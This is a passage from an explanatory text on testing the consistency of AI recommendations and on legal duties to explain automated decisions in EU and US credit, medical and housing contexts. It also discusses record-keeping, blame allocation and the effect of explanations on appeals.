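The first test that a recommendation fails determines its warrant, and a recommendation that passes all four has strong warrant. Suppose a model recommends the laptop in all ten repetitions and however the question is worded, but recommends the tablet when the question is about art students who mainly draw. The laptop recommendation then has conditional warrant. A parent can still use it for an engineering student if the model also recommended the laptop when asked about engineering students, but it doesn't apply to an art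 student who mainly draws.

Vardi and Sedoc tested the method on 100 everyday and professional choices. They also asked 63 people to make these choices, collecting about 21 answers per choice. For all seven models, people agreed with each other more on questions where the model's recommendation had stronger warrant, and this relationship was statistically significant for six of them. Warrant also provided information about human agreement that the models' stated confidence did not. In a separate test of six models on 40 questions that experts had sorted by warrant beforehand, the average result never fell for any model as the expected warrant rose.

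This is decent evidence that the tests measure something real, but people can agree on a wrong choice. A model can also be consistently biased. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension choices, GPT-4 Turbo recommended riskier portfolios than GPT-4o when given the same information. Both models could pass every test and still give conflicting advice, so asking more than one model is worthwhile.

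The tests also cannot distinguish good reasons for changing a recommendation from bad ones. *AI Financial Advice* found that about a third of the difference between the shares of stocks recommended to men and women came from the gender label, not from differences in what they had asked. If adding "I am a woman" changed which of two funds the model recommended, the method would report conditional warrant, as it does for the art students. The user has to decide whether the condition is sensible.

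The pass-or-fail rule is also strict. If a model recommends the laptop 95% of the time, all ten repetitions will agree on it only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). In the other 40% of cases, the laptop would get no warrant, the same result as if the model had chosen at random. Vardi and Sedoc record the number of reversals at each stage, which is more informative than the category alone.

A user can try a shorter version by hand. The person with the credit card debt could ask again in a new conversation, list the options in a different order, and then add facts about their situation one at a time. If the suggestion changes when they mention that their employer is cutting jobs, they should find out how safe their job is before spending the $3,000.

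## What the law requires to be explained

A user can test a chatbot's suggestion by changing the question and asking again, but someone refused a loan usually can't do this with the bank's model. Several laws therefore require organizations to explain automated decisions or recommendations. In the European Union, the main ones are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act. In the United States, Regulation B covers refusals of credit, and medical device law includes a condition about explaining recommendations to clinicians.

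In the EU laws, a controller is the organization responsible for someone's personal data. A provider develops an AI system, and a deployer uses it. High-risk systems include those used for listed purposes, such as hiring or credit assessment, and those in regulated products, such as medical devices.

| Rule | Who explains what to whom | What triggers it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
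| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The controller gives the person meaningful information about the logic of a decision | A decision by automated processing alone, with legal or similarly significant effects | In force |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender explains the credit assessment to the consumer | Automated processing of personal data plays a part in the assessment | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
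| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The provider enables the deployer to interpret and oversee the system | The system is high-risk | Postponed to 2 December 2027 (listed purposes) or 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision to the person affected | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects, based on a system for a listed purpose | Uncertain |
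| US device law, section 520(o)(1)(E) | The developer enables clinicians to review the basis of a recommendation | The developer wants its software to stay outside the device rules | In force |
| US Regulation B, section 1002.9 | The lender gives the applicant specific reasons | The lender refuses credit or takes another adverse action | In force |

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice and then decides for themselves generally has no right to an explanation under these rules, because no organization has made a decision about them.

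### The €10 phone contract

The leading EU case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that CK was not creditworthy. But the information the agency later gave CK suggested very good credit. The agency added only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

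An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already complied. CK went to court again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court concluded that the agency should disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the GDPR requires.

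Scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruling that it does. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and easily understood form.

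Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computing step meets this standard. One of the Court's reasons is that the GDPR lets people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. A controller can't use a system's complexity as grounds for refusing to explain it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

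The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful, but CK has little means of checking whether it is. The Vienna court's expert had proposed giving CK a list of other scores from the same period for comparison, but the Court of Justice did not require this. If a controller believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

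Adding a human to the process does not always take a decision outside Article 15(1)(h). In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that the Consumer Credit Directive avoids much of this problem because it covers any assessment that involves automated processing. According to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), the directive also lets consumers request human intervention and a review of the decision, and its provisions apply from 20 November 2026.

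### The AI Act after its postponement

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act give loan applicants nothing directly and protect them only indirectly. The provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, and must design it so that people can oversee it. In a bank, the loan officer should be able to understand the system's limits, watch for over-reliance on it, and override it.

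Article 86 gives the applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. The right covers only the listed purposes, so it does not apply to a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. It also applies only as far as other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already covers explanations there.

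In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among the purposes for which duties were postponed.

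It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the postponement as covering most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, which includes Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it may have applied since the original date of 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and most rules for those systems don't apply yet. Anyone who relies on Article 86 before December 2027 will probably face a dispute about whether it is in force.

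### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B covers credit refusals whether a person, a formula or a language model made the decision. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that the notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them. Citing internal policies or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough under section 1002.9(b)(2).

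The official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". For scoring systems, it accepts several ways of finding the main reasons. One is to look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose a lender's system gives these points:

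| Factor | Applicant | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | 8 | 18 | −10 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 12 | −7 |
| Income | 20 | 22 | −2 |
| Age of car | 6 | 7 | −1 |

The notice would name existing debt and length of residence. The lender doesn't have to say that the residence was too short, let alone how long it should have been. The applicant therefore gets accurate reasons but may not know what to change. A counterfactual of the kind the Court of Justice suggested would be more useful.

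Lenders must still explain refusals, although the CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance on this duty. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that on 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew two circulars on refusal notices, one about complex algorithms and the other warning lenders against vague or overly broad reasons. Neither withdrawal changed the regulation, and the commentary still requires lenders using scoring systems to disclose the real reasons, even if applicants may not see how those reasons relate to creditworthiness. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 made three main changes. One removed the test for practices that have discriminatory effects, and none concerned refusal notices.

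### When a clinician can check the basis

American medical device law does not regulate software for clinicians that meets four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a clinician's decision. It must also let the clinician independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that fails any of these conditions can be a medical device, which may need approval before sale. The review condition therefore gives developers a reason to explain recommendations, but it doesn't give clinicians or patients a right to an explanation.

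The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out how it interprets these conditions in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The latest version, from 29 January 2026, is guidance and not binding law. For the review condition, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the intended users, patients and purpose, and the medical information the software needs;
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation;
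- the sources, such as a guideline with its date or version;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data.

Software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. For instance, the FDA treats software that predicts a patient's risk of heart problems in the next 24 hours as a device, but does not intend to enforce the device rules for a similar tool that predicts future risk more generally. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not explained which decisions count as time-critical.

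Medical image analysis software, such as a program that diagnoses a spot on someone's arm from a photograph, falls under the device rules however well it explains its answer. Software that summarizes a radiologist's written findings may escape enforcement, but not if it also analyzes the scan. Software that gives recommendations to patients is also a device, although the FDA does not enforce the rules for some of these products.

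The condition concerns whether the software is meant to enable independent review, not how well clinicians catch its errors. The FDA says only that some developers may need usability testing. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors could check CORA's sources, but most of those who had first answered correctly abandoned their answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. Software could therefore allow independent review without preventing overreliance.

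### One model under several rules

Suppose a language model reads loan applications and drafts recommendations, which a loan officer accepts or changes. Suppose a hospital also uses the model to draft treatment plans from patients' notes. The table shows whether each of three common kinds of explanation would meet the legal requirements on its own. These answers are interpretations of the rules, not settled law.

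| Rule | Self-explanation | List of sources | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and Consumer Credit Directive | No, unless tests confirm that it is faithful | No, because it doesn't show how the lender used the applicant's data | No, but it can support an explanation in plain words |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No, because it leaves out the officer's part in the decision | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
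| FDA review condition | No, but it can connect a guideline to the patient | No, but it provides much of what a clinician needs to check | No, because it doesn't show whether the treatment is right |
| Regulation B | Only if it names the factors that really counted | No, because a lending policy is not a specific reason | Possibly, if the lender turns it into specific reasons |

A model's explanation of its own recommendation is the easiest kind to put into a letter but the riskiest to rely on for credit decisions. In Pawar and colleagues' test with financial advisors, a factor the model had not named often mattered more than one it had. A lender that copied the model's list of factors into a refusal notice could therefore leave out a principal reason. It would be safer to measure how much each fact about the applicant changes the recommendation and write the notice from the results, although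 such tests can miss factors whose effects overlap.

Under Regulation B, the reasons a lender must give also depend on the loan officer's role. If the officer makes the decision, the reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed. If a scoring system gives an unclear result and the officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the system and the officer's review. The commentary has no specific rule for a draft written by a model, but the second case seems closest. An officer who accepts the draft without reading the application has no reasons of their own to report.

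Under the GDPR, by contrast, a careful officer may weaken the applicant's right to an explanation, because the more independently the officer decides, the harder it is to argue that the decision was automated. The Consumer Credit Directive still applies, because the decision involved automated processing.

In the hospital, sources are more useful because the clinician mainly needs to know whether the treatment suits the patient. A good explanation would quote the current guideline and show which of the patient's test results meet its criteria. It would still lack the general information that the FDA recommends, such as the data used to develop the software and the results of its validation. A developer who builds on another company's language model may have trouble describing the model's training data.

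### Whether a lawful explanation is enough

Górski argues that technical explanations can become a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies but the customer learns nothing useful. Weights and formulas help developers find faults, but most applicants can't use them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Edwards and Veale's similar point from 2017 that even an accurate attribution is not meaningful if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object to something.

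Górski instead proposes a justification like a judge's, with the facts of the case, the relevant rules and an argument connecting them to the decision. On this view, we shouldn't expect a bank to report its model's internal computations, just as we don't expect a judge to report which neurons fired. A justification would give a loan applicant something to dispute. If the bank says it refused them because their debts are too high, they could show that it counted one debt twice.

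A justification, like a self-explanation, can be plausible without being faithful. The Court of Justice and the CFPB require an account of what the decision-maker actually did, so a justification should add to a faithful explanation, not replace it.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) raise a different problem in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Even a faithful explanation may not show whether a decision was wrong. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who earns $40,000 and explains that it would have approved them at $40,100. The difference seems too small to matter, so one of the two decisions is probably wrong, but it could be the approval. The paper proves that counterfactual explanations like this one, and two other common methods, can reveal an error somewhere near the applicant's case but can't establish that the decision about the applicant was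 wrong.

They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing it. The bank may have used incorrect data about the applicant, or it may have overlooked relevant facts that would change the result. Equally good models may also disagree about the case. The third kind gives a minimum probability of error:

θ = min(share of models that approve, share of models that refuse)

If seven out of ten equally good models refuse the applicant and three approve, θ is 0.3. A model picked at random has a 30% chance of being wrong if refusal is correct, and a 70% chance if approval is correct. The chance of error is therefore at least 30%, assuming the data are correct. This is a good reason for someone to look at the application again, though it doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong.

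According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all this evidence, and standard technical explanations alone should not count as adequate compliance. The legal basis is strongest for evidence of incorrect data, because people have a separate right to see their personal data. The right to express a view also lets applicants submit facts that the bank missed. The case for disclosing disagreement between models is weaker, since it rests on a broad reading of the right to an explanation and a recital about minimizing errors. The Court of Justice also accepted that a counterfactual could be a sufficient explanation in a case like CK's.

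One reply is that an explanation can be useful without proving an error. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as having enough information to demand that a decision be revoked, which is a lower standard than proof of error. It quotes an earlier argument that counterfactuals help people contest decisions by showing the key variables. If an applicant learns that a different postcode would have led to approval, they have grounds to complain of unfair treatment, whether or not they would have repaid the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such ethical grounds exist but leave them out of their analysis.

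Another objection is that a lender would have to pay to train several models that all meet its standards in order to measure how much they disagree, and that letting applicants test different inputs could expose business secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that if a lender can't support people in contesting its decisions, it may be wrong to automate those decisions at all. A lender using a language model could run a rough, cheaper version of the test by submitting each application several times with harmless changes in wording. If the recommendation changed, the officer would know not to rely on it.

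## Records, responsibility and the chance to contest a decision

Someone who disputes a refused loan or benefit needs a person who has to respond. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship in which a person or organization must answer for a decision to someone who can question them, judge their conduct and impose consequences. Research on algorithms typically uses this definition, according to a survey cited in *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021). A model can write answers to questions about a decision, but nobody can dismiss it, fine it or make it pay damages. Its explanation can serve only as evidence when people hold each other to account.

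Suppose a city office uses a language model to draft decisions on housing aid. An applicant earns $2,450 a month, and the model recommends refusing aid because the limit is $2,400. A caseworker signs the letter. But the city raised the limit to $2,600 in January, and the office's search system retrieved last year's rules.

An investigator reconstructing this error needs a faithful explanation, one that shows what determined the recommendation. To judge whether the caseworker acted reasonably, the investigator also needs the explanation the caseworker was shown, even if it was unfaithful. The applicant needs a statement they can dispute. They can't do much with "You do not meet the income requirement," but if they are told that the limit is $2,400, they can look it up and find that the figure is out of date.

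### What to keep

The office can settle such questions later only if it saved the right things at the time:

| Record | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and the office's instructions to the model | Whether a new run uses the same system |
| The full input, including the applicant's documents | Whether the facts were correct and complete |
| Copies of the retrieved documents, with their dates | That the limit came from last year's rules |
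| The recommendation and explanation exactly as displayed | What the caseworker could have noticed |
| The caseworker's decision, when they made it and their stated reason | Whether they changed the draft or simply accepted it |

A link to the rules would not be enough, because the linked page may change. The caseworker's stated reason is the weakest record, since they can write "agree with recommendation" without reading anything. A log showing that they opened the rules before signing would be better evidence.

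A decision may not reveal who or what drafted it. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026), a South African lawyer recalls drafting an arbitration award as a trainee in 1999. The arbitrator gave directions and substantially revised the draft. The losing company learned of the trainee's role from the arbitrator's detailed fee notes and went to court, claiming that the arbitrator had delegated the decision. The court rejected the claim because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work. Someone who receives a letter drafted by a model probably won't see an invoice that mentions the model.

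### Why asking again gives a different explanation

If the office did not save the explanation, asking the model again won't recover it. By the time the applicant complains, someone may have updated the rules in the search system, and the same application would now be approved. The developer may also have replaced the model. Or the model may generate new reasons to fit the decision already made.

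The text can change even if the model, input and documents stay the same, because models usually pick each word partly at random. Developers can set this randomness to zero, but hardware may still round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, which can change the model's choice between two almost equally likely words. In the tests by Pawar and colleagues, a model's stated reasons changed between runs even at the zero setting, and they changed almost four times as much when it could use its own words instead of a fixed list. Part of this difference may come from the model giving the same factor different names. The researchers also point out that a stable explanation isn't necessarily true, because a model can repeat the same wrong reasons every time.

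Rerunning the model is more useful for finding the cause of an error. An investigator with complete records could run the application 20 times with last year's rules and 20 times with the current ones. If the model recommended refusal every time with the old rules and approval every time with the new ones, the outdated rules would explain the error. If it recommended refusal in only 12 of the 20 runs with the old rules, chance also played a part, and another applicant with the same income may have received the aid.

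Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that self-explanations can help developers, regulators and affected people audit and contest automated decisions, but consider them insufficient on their own for systems that make high-stakes decisions without a human.

### Who could have caught the error

According to *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, responsibility for harm to a patient usually falls on whoever could have anticipated and prevented it but did not. It is harder to assign when several people contributed. In the housing case, the same explanation would have been of very different use to the four parties:

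| Party | What they could have known from the explanation | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Nothing about this case, which it never saw, but its own tests could have shown that the model states limits without dates | Train the model to give the date of each rule |
| City office | That refusals were still citing the old limit months after the change | Search the stored explanations and correct the rules |
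| Caseworker | That the limit was wrong, if they knew the new one | Check the rules before signing |
| Applicant | That the office had their income right, but not that the limit was out of date | Look up the limit and object |

A caseworker may see one wrong limit as an isolated slip, but the office can see the same wrong limit in 300 letters, so it has the best chance of finding the cause. It would be unfair to hold only the caseworker responsible just because their name is on the letter.

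However, professionals often expect to carry the responsibility themselves. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of the junior doctors considered the clinician solely responsible for an adverse event involving AI, and 48% thought the clinician would share the responsibility. None considered the developer solely responsible. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome, and 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer.

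### Blame for the person who signed

Explanations may make it easier to blame the wrong party. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that a system which gives reasons for its decisions looks like something people can blame, which obscures its developers' role. An explanation can also make affected people wrongly believe they had control over the outcome. Designers could then shift blame onto the system or the people it harmed.

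The person who signs off can also become a scapegoat. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes on too much of the responsibility, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In the housing case, the office could argue that the caseworker saw the limit on the screen and should have noticed the mistake.

Experiments with mock jurors show that an AI's output can change how people judge a professional. *Fault Lines* (Garris, 2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In a case about bleeding in the brain that did not mention AI, about 56% sided with the patient. The share fell to 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, but rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found it. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleeding,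 telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third.

Some of the same researchers later tested the same kind of case with 282 mock jurors. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. Only 53% did so if the radiologist had also examined the scan before seeing the AI's result. The radiologist missed the bleeding in both versions, so the jurors gave credit for the extra check even though it had not helped the patient.

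This is a reason for professionals to record their own judgment before they see the AI's suggestion, but such a record doesn't prove that their decisions are better. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment with heart recordings, answering first did not make people more accurate overall. AJMC (2026) also notes that it is unknown whether a second look would protect a radiologist when the AI had missed the abnormality too.

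Fear of blame can encourage overreliance. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in the Penn State article that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a wrong disagreement will count against them. The patient then has unnecessary follow-up tests. Some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so a lawyer could find every warning a radiologist had rejected.

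Blame can also move after people learn that an AI cannot bear it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to divide the fault in cases such as one in which an AI agent deleted a business's data. About 36% assigned some of it to the AI in at least one of their two cases. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person, and participants divided the fault again. This is what one of them did in a case about a leaked manuscript:

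| | Victim | Company that deployed the AI | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Same proportions without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The participant's new division | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The company's share of the blame fell, although it had supplied the AI. In 27% of the cases in which people had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with more than a proportional share and the company with less. The figure rises to 73% if the company should have taken on the AI's whole share. The lower figure is better evidence that people moved the blame, because the higher one includes those who only scaled up the remaining shares. Some of the 27% may still be ordinary variation, since a shift of just over one percentage point could count. Such shifts matter to victims because their share of the fault can reduce their compensation.

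People sometimes blame the AI more than its user, as 50 participants did in the first experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026). They also thought the AI could have foreseen the outcome better than the user could (67.9 compared with 38.1). In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), by contrast, many participants criticized users for not understanding the AI's limits, and some of the more experienced participants blamed poor prompts. Doctors and caseworkers have a professional duty that ordinary users lack, so the juror studies of radiologists are probably a better guide to how people would judge them.

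None of the juror experiments varied whether the AI explained itself, so the claim that explanations shift blame rests mostly on argument. There is also a good reply to it. Escott's *Duty to give AI reasons* draws on the Court of Justice's point about automated decisions to argue that people who lose a case can't properly challenge the outcome without the reasons for it. If the explanation were hidden from the caseworker, their signature would still be on the letter, and mistakes would be harder to catch.

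A good record can also protect the person who signed a wrong letter. If it shows that the screen gave no date for the limit and that the office allowed four minutes per letter, an investigator has reason to look at the office. Without those details, the investigator has only the letter and the signature.

A human can have the formal power to decide without being able to use it. The Justice Speakers Institute calls it "delegation without accountability" when judges keep their authority but cannot assess an algorithm's reliability. Expertise in the subject may not be enough either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians, too, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. It seems fair to hold reviewers responsible for errors that the explanation made visible, provided they had the time, knowledge and authority to act on them.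 The organization that put them in that position should be responsible for other errors.

### When an explanation discourages an appeal

Some courts already use AI. Trinity College Dublin's *AI and the future of judicial systems* mentions its use in sentencing in the United States, Taiwan and Malaysia, and a German court that uses it to prepare template text for judgments on airline passengers' claims. Researchers at University College Dublin's business school and Trinity College Dublin tested how explanations affect people who receive an unfavorable ruling made with the help of AI. In the study, 859 adults in the UK imagined receiving such a ruling, according to a November 2026 press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. One group learned how the AI worked (a process explanation), another learned how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome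 explanation), and a third got no explanation.

On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The average intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with a process explanation and 4.33 with an outcome explanation, both still above the middle of the scale. The participants imagined the case and had nothing at stake, so real litigants may react differently.

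The researchers present the results as good news for courts, since explanations made the process seem fairer. People who feel that a court has treated them with respect may accept a correct ruling and save themselves the cost of a hopeless appeal. But the same fall in appeals could also mean that people are giving up good cases. Suppose a court issues 100 unfavorable rulings, 20 of them wrong. (These numbers are invented.)

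| | Appeals against the 20 wrong rulings | Appeals against the 80 right rulings | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Explanation that only reassures | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Explanation that helps people judge their case | 16 | 24 | 40 |

Both explanations reduce appeals to 40, but one leaves 12 wrong rulings unchallenged and the other only four. So the average intention to appeal can't show whether justice has improved, just as the overall rate of following suggestions can't show whether people rely on a model appropriately.

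Two details of the Dublin results suggest that the explanations had their effect largely by reassuring people. The process explanation lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as the outcome explanation, though a general account of how an AI works doesn't help people judge whether the ruling in their own case is wrong. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust, and a polite, fluent explanation of a wrong ruling might well have the same effect. This is not proof, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign the feeling of respect as they could the explanations. Still, the results give courts more reason than the press release suggests to worry that explanations will make people less likely to contest rulings.

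An explanation can also be designed to help people object. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use AI to replace standard refusal letters with individual ones that state what evidence an appeal would need. The housing office's letter could give the applicant's income, the limit and the date of the rules, and add that an appeal would succeed if the income was lower or a different limit applied. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Górski, Kolářová and Schmude, 2025) recommends also giving people a justification, which might let the applicant object that the office should not have counted a one-off bonus.

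Readers seem to want help understanding court judgments. The 34 people surveyed for *JudgmentLens* (2026), a tool for reading judgments, found the judge's reasoning among the hardest parts to understand. Interviewees connected reading a judgment with deciding what to do next, and some worried that an AI's explanation might not be faithful to the judgment.

The usual measures would not show courts which effect their explanations have. Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and justice* (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI in British administrative, civil and family justice. It found that organizations measure efficiency, not whether AI helps people deal with their legal problems, as Jones (2026) reports in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*. Measured by efficiency, a drop in appeals looks like a success. Courts could test their explanations better by having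 independent judges review a random sample of the rulings that nobody appealed. If the explanations work as they should, fewer of those rulings will turn out to be wrong.
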